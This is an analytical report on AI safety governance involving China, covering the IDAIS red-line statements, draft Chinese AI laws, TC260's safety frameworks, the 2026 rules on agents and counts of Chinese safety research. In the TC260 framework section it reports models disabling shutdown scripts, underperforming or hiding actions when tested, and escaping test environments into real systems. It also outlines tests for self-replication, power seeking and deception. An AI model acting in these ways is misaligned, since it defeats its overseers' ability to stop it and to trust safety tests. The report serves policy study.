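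The organisers released the statement on 31 October, the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, shared the stage there with the American commerce secretary. China, the United States, the European Union and 25 other countries then signed a declaration, according to The Diplomat's *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China* (2024). The signatories promised to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on frontier AI safety but set no red lines (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

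### The Beijing red lines

The scientists proposed their own red lines for AI in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The 24 signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who hadn't signed the Oxford statement, and 13 people from China. Those 13 included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu (Z.AI); and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, which created TikTok.

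IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines but has only general advice on testing, so the checks described here are the obvious ones. Researchers already use most of them in some form.

- *Autonomous replication or improvement.* No system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", and building a new system of similar ability counts too. A tester can put a model in a sealed network with access to its own files and see whether it gets a working copy running on another machine. Improvement is harder to test, because AI already helps engineers to build its successors. Taken literally, the "and" means that a company can't simply give permission and walk away.
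- *Power seeking.* No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". The tester gives an agent an ordinary task, leaves passwords or money within reach that the task doesn't require, and counts how often the agent takes them. Somebody still has to decide what "unduly" means.
- *Assisting weapon development.* No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The usual check is an uplift study, in which one group works with the model, another has only the internet, and researchers compare the results on harmless stand-in tasks. The signatories didn't say how big a difference is substantial.
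- *Cyberattacks.* No system should be able to carry out, on its own, an attack that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Testers build a copy of a company's network and see how far the model gets without human help.
- *Deception.* No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines. This is the most difficult to check, since an honest model and a very good liar get the same score. Testers can compare how a model behaves when it seems to think nobody is watching, or retrain it to see whether it was hiding an ability.

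Three of the five red lines concern what a system is *able* to do, which is stricter than forbidding the act. A model that could do something prohibited but never has would still violate them. This also makes testing harder, because a capable model may fail a test if the tester gives it poor instructions or too little time.

Under the signatories' proposal, developers would have to show that their systems won't cross the red lines, and countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. That would make the red lines enforceable, but the United States and China would have to let foreigners audit their AI rules.

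Chinese officials attended, and Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* quotes a report that called their attendance "tacit official endorsement". The organisers wrote that officials were enthusiastic about the statement when the scientists presented it. This is weak evidence of support, because the officials may have been being polite to a visiting Turing Award winner, and none of them signed the statement.

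### Venice and Shanghai

The group met in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024 and turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 31 signatories, including former Irish president Mary Robinson, Tang Jie of Zhipu, researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic, the first signatory from a leading American developer.

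IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) adds an early-warning threshold before each red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. Above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent experts might have to approve the case before training or release went further. Engineers already write safety cases in other dangerous industries, but nobody has an agreed way to measure how likely a language model is to deceive its operators, so the statement called for evidence that researchers did not yet know how to produce. The signatories knew this and asked for global funds to pay for the missing research.

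They also wanted national authorities to agree on incident reports and contingency plans, and wanted an international body to bring those authorities together. States would be expected to cooperate on safety and keep that cooperation separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, and 32 people signed its statement. Earlier statements had mostly described loss of control as a future danger. The main change in this one was the claim that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at control. The signatories asked for red lines that outsiders can verify and for research into systems that are safe by design. The new signatories included Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, which was as close as any of the first four statements came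 to a Chinese government signature. Zhou Bowen, whose Shanghai AI Laboratory helped to host the meeting, attended but isn't listed as a signatory, although two of his researchers are.

### London and the turn to attackers

The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, was about people who use AI to carry out attacks. The four founders signed its statement with other scientists and governance experts. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in English and Chinese.

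The signatories expected "non-state actors with minimal capacity" to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wrote that frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. On that evidence, some models were at or over the fourth Beijing red line two years after the scientists set it. The timeline for biology was slower, though frontier systems outperformed experts with PhDs on tasks relevant to designing pathogens.

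Their proposals were more practical than before. Governments and developers would use "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone" to set levels of cyber ability that trigger testing and, if necessary, a delayed release. Trusted defenders would get early access so they could repair their systems before the release. Developers would filter dangerous biology out of the training data for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. Laboratories that make DNA to order would have to screen customers' requests.

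The section on open weights is a bigger concession than it looks, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Much of the burden of a rule that delays such releases would fall on Chinese companies.

Misuse had come up before, when the Oxford group worried about terrorists building weapons of mass destruction, but at London loss of control was reduced to a brief warning near the end. Part of the reason is surely that cyberattacks had become an urgent problem. Misuse is also an easier topic diplomatically, because the US and Chinese governments both fear criminals and terrorists, and neither has to accuse the other. But this focus leaves out the hackers who work for governments, whom each side complains about most.

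The two versions of the statement define "non-state actors" differently. In English they are individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities. In Chinese they are actors whom no government has authorised, so a private hacker working for an intelligence agency might count under the first definition but not the second. In the closing appeal, the English version has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Neither version's figures are serious estimates, so the slip does little harm, but it supports the 2020 paper.

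### The longer reports

In May 2024, *Science* published the paper that Yao and Xue Lan wrote with Hinton and Bengio in 2023. Zhang Ya-Qin and the political scientist Gao Qiqi were also co-authors.

That month, the British government published the interim version of what is now the International AI Safety Report. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, took part, along with the European Union and the United Nations. Rival countries can support a survey of the evidence more easily than a list of demands. Bucknall and colleagues think such reviews can help rivals agree, but warn that governments may influence them to serve their own interests.

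The Singapore Consensus sets research priorities. It began with a meeting in April 2025, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated it after a second meeting in May 2026. Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhou Bowen and Brian Tse of Concordia AI are five of the 14 members of its steering committee. The contributors come from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei as well as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. No IDAIS statement up to 2025 included people from so many of the companies that build AI models.

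The 2025 edition covered risk assessment, safer development and control of systems in use. The new edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because the growing number of incidents shows that prevention is not enough. It also gives more attention to models that can detect when they are being tested, and to companies that use AI to supervise other AI. A companion report lists ten principles for managing agents, such as giving them only the access they need and ensuring that people can interrupt them. The contributors call all this a scientific consensus, not a policy document, so companies can take part without making any commitments.

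Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng worked together again on the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The World Internet Conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual event run by China's internet regulator. They led the programme, but the writing group came entirely from Chinese organisations. The other contributors include Tencent, Alibaba Cloud, state media and a few European professors, but none from an American university or AI developer.

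This report proposes a global system of AI governance centred on the United Nations. It draws on models from nuclear inspection, climate science, trade disputes and public health, and cites IDAIS as an example of scientists building agreement. It also condemns export controls as a "zero-sum game mindset" and takes its guiding vision from Xi Jinping's slogan of a "community with a shared future for humankind". It says recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but the database it uses draws on news articles, so some of the increase must come from journalists writing more about AI.

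Western academics who help lead such a project gain an audience in China, but they also put their names to a text that includes Chinese foreign policy. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether the safety proposals are acted on.

### What governments and companies took up

The IDAIS statements' clearest influence is on a risk framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. According to Concordia AI, it has red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research. Four of the five Beijing red lines closely match lines in the framework, and the laboratory tested 18 models against it. IDAIS doesn't deserve all the credit, because Zhou had proposed yellow and red lines in July 2024, after Beijing but before Venice, and some Western companies already had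 their own thresholds.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, AI developers promised to determine when a model's risks would be unacceptable. These limits are similar to red lines, but each company sets its own.

Official Chinese texts borrow less. The action plan that the World AI Conference in Shanghai released in 2025 calls for shared platforms so that countries can recognise each other's safety tests, which resembles a Venice proposal for mutual recognition. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) asked for emergency response systems and for AI that "always remains under human control". It also warned that frontier AI may threaten critical infrastructure, three months after the London group had said so. According to MIRI, Xi used similar words about emergency response and loss of control at the same conference.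 These phrases are too general to prove any influence. Xi was already asking for "controllable" AI in 2018, and a government could easily learn that hackers attack power grids without a scientists' meeting.

None of these texts commits anyone to the most demanding proposals, such as spending a third of AI research money on safety, shutting down every copy of a dangerous model, or making market access depend on an international audit. The best-known AI agreement between the American and Chinese leaders, made in November 2024, was to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements don't address that subject.

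### The same few people?

One fair criticism of the IDAIS statements is that the same people keep signing them. IDAIS lists 106 signatures on the first four statements, from 58 people. Six people signed all four, or seven counting Zhang Ya-Qin, but two IDAIS pages are inconsistent about whether he signed at Venice. About 25 of the 58 are based in China, and at least six of those hold posts at Tsinghua University.

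The group is small, though it includes far more people from Chinese institutions than the one who attended Asilomar, and about half of the 58 signatories signed only once. Some repeat attendance is also useful, because people who have met four times can probably speak more frankly than strangers. The main weakness is that participants are invited. Scientists who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to attend, so a "consensus" statement can't show what most Chinese or Western researchers believe.

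Another complaint is that the signatories don't run the leading laboratories. This is mostly true of the Americans. Bowman is a researcher at Anthropic, and no head of a leading American company has signed. Some Chinese executives have signed, but that hasn't settled much. Zhang Peng signed the 2024 Beijing red line on self-improvement, and Tang Jie signed the Venice statement that developers must show they won't cross such lines. Their company later planned to spend two years on self-improving AI, which fits the Beijing wording only if people approve each round and take part in it.

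### What can rivals share safely?

The most serious objection to joint safety research is that it can help a rival. For example, training a model on human feedback makes it both better behaved and more useful, so a country that shares the method also helps its rival build a better product. Bucknall and colleagues list four risks of joint work: it might advance what AI can do everywhere, help the rival more than one's own country, reveal secrets about other things such as power grids or weapons, or give the rival a chance to plant a hidden weakness.

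They then apply these four tests to four kinds of work and find that two are easier to share. One is writing common protocols, such as a standard definition of an AI incident, because this mostly records what everybody already knows. The other is research on verification, meaning ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. A developer can prove a number it already knows without anyone learning how to build a better model.

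Verification has its own risks. An inspector in a data centre may notice the security system, and a partner who helps design the checking tool could build in a way to cheat. For the first problem, the researchers point to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution. For the second, they suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

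Sharing infrastructure and testing models together is harder. A cluster of chips for safety research can also train a more dangerous model. Testers need to draw out the most a model can do, and their methods may also improve it. For example, telling models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks and later became part of how some products work. A precise test for skill at making weapons also gives someone who wants to make them a score to aim for. Tests for bias or false statements carry much less of this risk.

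The ranking rests on argument and historical examples, not on measured leaks, and it leaves out how much good each kind of cooperation would do. Its authors aren't neutral either, since Saad Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, and Bengio is a co-author. Still, they are candid about the dangers. Their strongest precedent is from the early 1960s, when the United States, which led in the technology, deliberately shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered the United States too.

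On this analysis, the Beijing red lines are hard to enforce jointly, because checking them requires the tests that rivals should hesitate to share. The London signatories proposed a way around this, in which each leading AI country would build its own capacity to test for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. Governments would then need a reason to believe each other's results. Bucknall and colleagues say that hardware methods for checking how a country uses its AI chips are still at an early stage.

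## What have Chinese experts asked the law to do, and what has the state written?

International statements are not legally binding, so Chinese experts who want AI companies to have legal duties must persuade their own government. They have had some success with rules on news feeds, delivery work and chatbots. The state has written mostly guidance on loss of control of AI. China still has no general AI law, although two groups of scholars have drafted one.

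### How an idea becomes a rule

Sheehan describes Chinese AI policymaking as a funnel with four layers. First, something changes in the world, such as a new kind of app appearing. Party ideology and Xi's stated priorities then determine whether officials see a problem. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue about remedies, and finally the ministries write the text and compete for influence over it. In practice, proposals move back and forth between the layers.

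The 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms began as a response to Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose each reader's stories, which weakened the Party's control over what the public read. Its scope widened after a 2020 magazine article described how delivery companies' algorithms set routes and times that exploited food couriers and put them in danger. The article drew on research by Chinese sociologists and caused an outcry. Within a year, as Sheehan recounts in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), regulators had added a clause requiring companies to protect the right to fair pay and adequate rest for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. The clause probably wouldn't exist without the sociologists' research.

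The experts wanted less regulation in the 2023 measures on generative AI. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the CAC, the internet regulator, published a draft that would have made companies responsible for the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. No company that trains a language model on a large part of the internet can guarantee that. The draft also required the model's answers to be true, although language models regularly make things up. Companies would have had to retrain a model within three months of learning that some content had become illegal, according to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*.

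Scholars held roundtables and published articles that proposed specific changes. Baidu, which had released its chatbot to invited users a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar ones. The final version appeared in July, and Singer and Sheehan find many of the experts' suggestions in it. Companies now had to take effective steps to improve the accuracy of their data, but they didn't have to guarantee it. The final version also dropped the three-month deadline and excluded systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency in charge of growth, signed second, ahead of five other bodies. Signing order is a rough guide to influence in Beijing, so this suggests that the NDRC had gained a say over the internet regulator's rules.

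Both cases suggest that scholars have the most success when they ask for what the leadership already favors. The couriers got their protections during a crackdown on technology companies, when the Party was willing to burden those companies. By the summer of 2023 the economy was weak, youth unemployment had passed 21% and ChatGPT had shown that American companies were ahead. Officials had their own reasons to regulate the industry lightly, and Baidu and the scholars wanted similar things, so it's hard to tell whose request influenced them. Neither case is much evidence that scientists could get strict rules on frontier AI while the leadership wanted growth.

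The measures kept one strong control, requiring a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before it launches a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Companies filed 238 such services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. At the CAC's first meetings with companies about their algorithms, its officials reportedly understood so little of the technology that company staff had to explain it with metaphors, though the officials have since gained much more experience.

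TC260, the standards committee, then wrote the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services*, which set out in detail how companies should comply. In the introduction to the early 2024 version, TC260 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also asked them to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. This was about six months before the first national framework on AI safety. But the committee attached no test to this passage, although it required companies to check their models' answers to a large bank of questions, most of them about forbidden or harmful content. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that by early 2025 the plans for future technical standards also covered frontier risks.

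### The Academy of Social Sciences draft

In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a general AI law for the legislature. The law would cover AI as a whole, as the European Union's AI Act does, whereas each of China's existing rules covered one group of uses. Scholars began drafting their own proposals without waiting for an official draft.

A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state body, published an expert draft that August, a full text of a possible law with no legal force. The English version is DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a guest translation that Concordia AI organised.

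The draft centres on a "negative list" of AI products and services. A company would need a permit before it developed or offered anything on the list. For everything else, the provider would only have to file information with the government within ten working days of launch. To get a permit, a company would have to be a legal entity in China with a Chinese citizen in charge. It would also need staff who specialise in safety and human supervision, an ethics review system, technical means of keeping the AI under control and an emergency plan. The regulator would have 45 days to decide after receiving a complete application, and could extend that by ten days.

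This is strict because the permit covers research as well as sales. A company would also have to reapply whenever a technical improvement changed the risks, so a developer that improves its main model every few months could spend much of the year waiting for permission. The researchers don't say whether it could keep working while it waits.

The weak point is how systems get on the list. The regulator would consider how important the AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if somebody attacked it, tampered with it, destroyed it or obtained it illegally. These criteria suit the software that runs a power grid, but they fit badly with Andrew Yao's worry that a model nobody has tampered with could deceive its own developers. A regulator who shared his concern could probably find a way to list such a model, although deception by the model itself is not among the criteria.

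General-purpose AI gets separate treatment in Article 43, on foundation models, which are large models that other companies build products on. (The draft uses the term without defining it.) Developers of foundation models would have four main duties, whether or not their models were on the list:

- run a system to prevent, monitor and handle risks to national security, the public and individuals;
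- cut off other developers and providers who seriously break the law;
- set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise how they develop the model;
- publish a social responsibility report every year.

The most interesting idea here is the independent supervisors, who would see a model during development, when outsiders normally can't. But the company would set up the supervisory body itself, and the draft gives that body no stated power to stop anything. Article 43 also doesn't mention tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a weapon. A separate article requires that people be able to intervene and take over from an AI system at any time, but it applies only to providers on the negative list.

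A new National AI Office would run the whole system and be in charge of both developing and managing AI. This would give one office clear responsibility, which no Chinese ministry has now, but a body that has to promote an industry will find it harder to say no to it. For serious violations, the office could fine a company up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4% of the previous year's revenue. It could also fine a company up to 4% of revenue for working without a permit, though the article that sets this penalty mistakenly cites a clause about the public's right to ask questions.

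The group tried to ease the burden on companies. It devoted a chapter to state support, including public computing power, shared data and government agencies that buy AI first. It also proposed leaving a list of minor offences unpunished and sometimes sparing companies from prosecution if they put their compliance in order. In civil cases, though, a developer that had failed in its duties would have to pay for the damage unless it could prove it wasn't at fault.

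### The rival draft

In March 2024 a second group of scholars published its own draft. One of the group's leaders was Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, whom Sheehan lists among the notable voices in China's debate on AI rules. Instead of the negative list, the group proposed a category called "critical AI", whose developers and providers would have extra duties. The category would cover AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's basic rights, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use.

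That last criterion reaches frontier models more directly than anything in the Academy's draft. Before training starts, a company knows roughly how much computing power it will use, so it can tell whether the duties will apply. But computing power is only a rough proxy for danger. As training methods improve, a company can build an equally capable model with less computing power, so the regulator has to keep lowering the threshold.

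Both groups wanted closer oversight of the most important systems and lighter treatment for the rest. They disagreed about how much the state should delay companies. A negative list stops work until an official approves it, whereas the critical AI category mainly adds duties to work that goes ahead. Zhang had already titled an analysis of the 2023 measures with a phrase common in Party circles, which Singer and Sheehan translate as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". That is a reasonable argument about cyber defence, since a country without good AI will struggle to protect itself from countries that have it, but it doesn't address dangers that come from the development itself.

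The Academy's group could reply that a permit is the only one of these tools that works before the harm is done. Licensing is normal for medicines and nuclear plants, but regulators in those fields know what to look for. In 2023 nobody could have told a National AI Office which test results should lead it to refuse a permit. That was a good argument for Zhang's approach at the time, but it weakens as testing improves.

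### What happened to the general law

The State Council listed the AI law again in its 2024 legislative plan. In its 2025 plan, it dropped the law and mentioned only legislative work on AI's "healthy development". Singer and Sheehan connect the delay to the push for growth after ChatGPT, when officials preferred to adjust existing rules bit by bit. In October 2025 the legislature added a short article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, with general language on research, ethics and risk monitoring.

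AI legislation came up again in 2026. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the same ministry, said in September that China was making "continued efforts to improve laws and regulations" on AI. Neither statement commits the government to a single general law, since "AI legislation" could equally mean a few more amendments and another regulation on one kind of product.

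Regulating bit by bit has some advantages. The CAC had rules on chatbots in force within nine months of ChatGPT's release, while European lawmakers were still negotiating. Sheehan points out that each regulation also gave officials tools, such as the algorithm registry, that they could reuse in the next one.

This leaves a gap that matters a lot for frontier risk. The 2023 generative AI measures apply when a company offers a service to the public. A laboratory's most capable model may run inside the company for months before outsiders can use it, and the measures don't cover it during that time. The OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 escaped during testing. The measures would not yet apply to a similar model under test in Beijing or Hangzhou. The Academy's draft would have covered it if the regulator had put it on the list.

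### Three frameworks in three years

The most explicit official writing on loss of control is in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the committee prepares under the CAC's guidance. TC260 released the first version on 9 September 2024 to put Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). SESEC is a European office that follows Chinese standards. New versions followed in September 2025 and on 14 September 2026.

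The framework is guidance, so a company breaks no law by ignoring it. The foreign ministry described version 3.0 as a set of recommendations, according to ETV Bharat. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, also accepted that the framework is not law in a state television interview, carried in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He called it a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company, and thought companies would also follow it to win users' trust. Regulators have already measured Baidu and Alipay against an optional standard, the 2018 one on privacy.

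| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Nobody can rule out that future AI will obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | The same may follow a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence | Some models have reportedly refused to shut down, hidden their abilities or broken out of tests |
| Guiding principle | No separate principle on loss of control | Adds "trusted application, preventing loss of control" | Keeps the principle and singles out agents |
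| Main emphasis | Risks in AI itself and in its use | Wider effects on society; basic rules for trustworthy AI | Agents, robots and AI-driven cyberattacks |

The most alarming warnings in versions 1.0 and 2.0 concern the future. TC260 warned in 2024 that AI might one day compete with humans for control, and a year later it added a way this could happen quickly (the wording for both versions follows the Reuters report). According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new principle in 2.0 a "major leap" in the logic of governance. He was writing on the CAC's own website, where harsh criticism would be unlikely. Sheehan and Singer were also struck by the growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

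TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) reads differently from earlier versions because some of the behaviour it describes is no longer hypothetical. Its section on model faults covers models that gain permissions and resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive testers, hide their capabilities or refuse instructions. A box gives three examples from industry reports. Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Some noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or covered up what they had done. Others exploited a weakness in the test environment to improve their scores, escaped the environment and broke into real systems outside it.

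TC260 doesn't name the models, but the shutdown example closely resembles experiments that Palisade Research, an American group, published in 2025, and the break-in seems to involve OpenAI's agent. So the committee took much of its evidence from Western tests and accidents, as CAICT had taken wording from Asilomar. These examples also suit Beijing fairly well, since the best-known cases involve American models. But the committee's general conclusion, that such behaviour makes systems harder to interrupt and safety tests harder to trust, applies to Chinese models too.

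In the preface, the committee goes further and writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve on their own. The main Chinese principles of 2019 and 2021 had left out runaway self-improvement. Clause 22 of the Asilomar principles called for strict controls on it, but the committee asks only for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress could escape human prediction and control. It also keeps innovation as the first priority in its list of principles, and in the same passage proposes research into common rules for catastrophic AI risks.

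### What the third framework recommends

The countermeasures are more practical than the preface. Geopolitechs thought version 1.0 worked more like a declaration of goals. Version 3.0 has guidelines for those who develop, deploy, run or use AI, and appendices on grading risks and managing agents. Regulators would match the measures to the risk, which depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread.

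A commentary on the Korean news site OhmyNews compares the appendix on agents to personnel management. An organisation gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person has to approve high-risk operations. When the organisation retires an agent, it cancels the agent's credentials and ends any processes still running. These measures are good practice against careless agents and against hackers who take one over. They do less about the models in the committee's own box, since those models got round the controls people had set for them, and an identity number is useful only if the agent can't get another.

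Companies would assess themselves, outside bodies would verify the results and regulators would carry out spot checks, as an official at a CAC-affiliated institute explains in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, who works at the CAC's data and technology centre, says that China still lacks routine professional testing for poisoned training data, for back doors in open-source components and for how well a model's safeguards work. Outside bodies can't verify much of the companies' results until those tests exist.

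The framework acknowledges that users may remove or weaken the safeguards on open-weight models, where Chinese companies lead, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also says that closed models have opaque rules that outsiders can hardly audit. Most American safety researchers would agree with both points. They would be more surprised to find export controls listed among AI's inherent safety risks, on the grounds that "individual countries" could cut off chips and software. The word *anquan* is broad enough to cover a supply failure, so the committee could put it in the same chapter as a model that won't switch off.

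### The 2026 rules on agents

The most specific official policy so far also concerns agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, intervening, and recovering afterwards. They listed "operational loss of control" as a risk, along with poisoned data and manipulated algorithms.

According to Forkast, developers have to sort an agent's decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's permission and those that the agent may make alone. A travel assistant might compare flights by itself, ask before it pays and let only the user cancel a trip. Users have a right to know what the agent decides on its own, and they keep the final say.

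This is a sensible way to design a product, and it puts into practice the demand for human control in the Ethical Norms of 2021. It works as long as the user can see what the agent is doing. A user who has to approve hundreds of small decisions an hour will soon click "yes" without reading. And if an agent conceals what it does, the user can't exercise the right to overrule its decisions.

It's also unclear how binding the May document is. Reuters calls it guidelines in one report and a policy in another, while Forkast calls it a regulation. Officials have since begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI says would be the first in the world, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The decision to draft one suggests that the May document is not enough on its own.

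TC260 had done some of the groundwork in a 90-page report on agents. The report matches 11 threats to countermeasures and mostly covers everyday problems such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* interprets the report's proposals to limit agents' autonomy and let people intervene as showing some concern about loss of control. That may be right, but engineers would want the same measures even if they had never heard of superintelligence. The concern was easier to recognise by September 2026, when Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that get out of test environments and attack real systems.

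### Duties for frontier developers in the West

Western researchers also got less than they asked for. The 2023 Oxford statement called on governments to register the most capable models and require independent audits. In 2024 Hinton and Bengio supported a California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely and to have an outside audit every year.

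Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets similar requirements for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. In both states, companies write their own frameworks, and no official has to approve a model before release.

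The EU's AI Act requires more. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code on how to comply lists loss of control among the risks to assess.

China has no law in force with a comparable list of duties for frontier developers. The closest equivalents are in TC260's framework, which is voluntary. However, the CAC can keep a chatbot off the market until it passes an assessment, a power that neither American state has. The assessment is mainly about what the chatbot says, but officials could add tests for deception or self-copying to this procedure, which companies already go through before each launch.

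Some Chinese developers may face the stricter duties abroad before they do at home. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and the Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover those with systemic risk.

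## How much technical safety research is done in China, and what has it found?

By mid-2026 Chinese researchers were publishing 50 to 60 papers a month on frontier AI safety, up from about six a month in mid-2023. They have trained models to be less harmful, measured how often models deceive people and tested whether models can copy themselves. Much of this resembles Western research, often because it builds on the same earlier papers.

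### Counting the papers

These figures come from Concordia AI's database, which starts in April 2023. Concordia AI's spring 2024 report gives an average of six papers a month for the first seven months and nearly 15 for the next six. Brian Tse, Concordia's founder, wrote in *Time* in 2025 that the volume had more than doubled in a year. The latest figure is second-hand, from The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), a podcast episode in which the American host, Nathan Labenz, looks at the database after two weeks in China. Labenz puts the 2023 output at a couple of papers a month and calls the growth more than tenfold. Measured from Concordia's own 2023 count, the growth is between eightfold and tenfold.

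To qualify for the database, a paper or preprint must have a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and must study either large models or AI for scientific research. Concordia leaves out military AI and most of what English speakers call AI security, such as protecting a model's files from theft. It also leaves out safety research on smaller models, so the database undercounts work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because researchers in that field often choose small models that are easier to analyze.

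Unpublished company tests are also missing, and there may be many of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 Chinese model releases, according to *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* in The Indian Express.

The count also gives a hasty preprint the same weight as a prizewinning paper. Research on large models in general has grown greatly since 2023, so some of the increase would have happened even if Chinese researchers had not become more interested in safety. Determining whether safety's share has grown would require a count of all Chinese papers on large models, selected by the same rules.

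Nobody seems to have counted Western papers by Concordia's rules. Labenz asked chatbots for a rough number and got anything from 50 to a few hundred a month for the English-speaking countries. He concludes that the West is ahead by a multiple but not by an order of magnitude. At the low end of that range, China would be level with the West, so the estimate can't really support the claim that the West is ahead by a multiple.

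Concordia's lists of research groups are harder to compare with each other. The October 2023 list had 13 groups. The spring 2024 list had 11, because Concordia had tightened its criteria. Each group now needed at least one researcher with three or more frontier safety papers on which they were among the last two or three authors, where senior researchers are usually listed. Tse said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that there were about 31 groups by 2025, most of them in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong. "Chinese" is a slightly loose label even here, since the ByteDance team on the 2024 list did its safety research in the United States.

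Concordia also tried to judge quality. In eight of the 11 groups, a senior safety author had won or been in the running for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or ranked in the top 2% of the field by citations. This shows that established scientists had taken up the subject, which helps attract students. These honours are weaker evidence of the quality of their safety papers, because people usually earn them for earlier work on something else.

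### Who does the work

Nearly all the groups are in universities, state-backed laboratories or companies. In the United States and Britain, much early safety research came from small nonprofits funded by a few wealthy donors, but China has hardly any such nonprofits. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* attributes this to a lack of funding more than to ideology. Chinese charities must work under the Party's leadership, foreign donors face heavy restrictions, and a graduate who worries about AI has few options besides an underfunded PhD. The article estimates Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250 million to $600 million a year.

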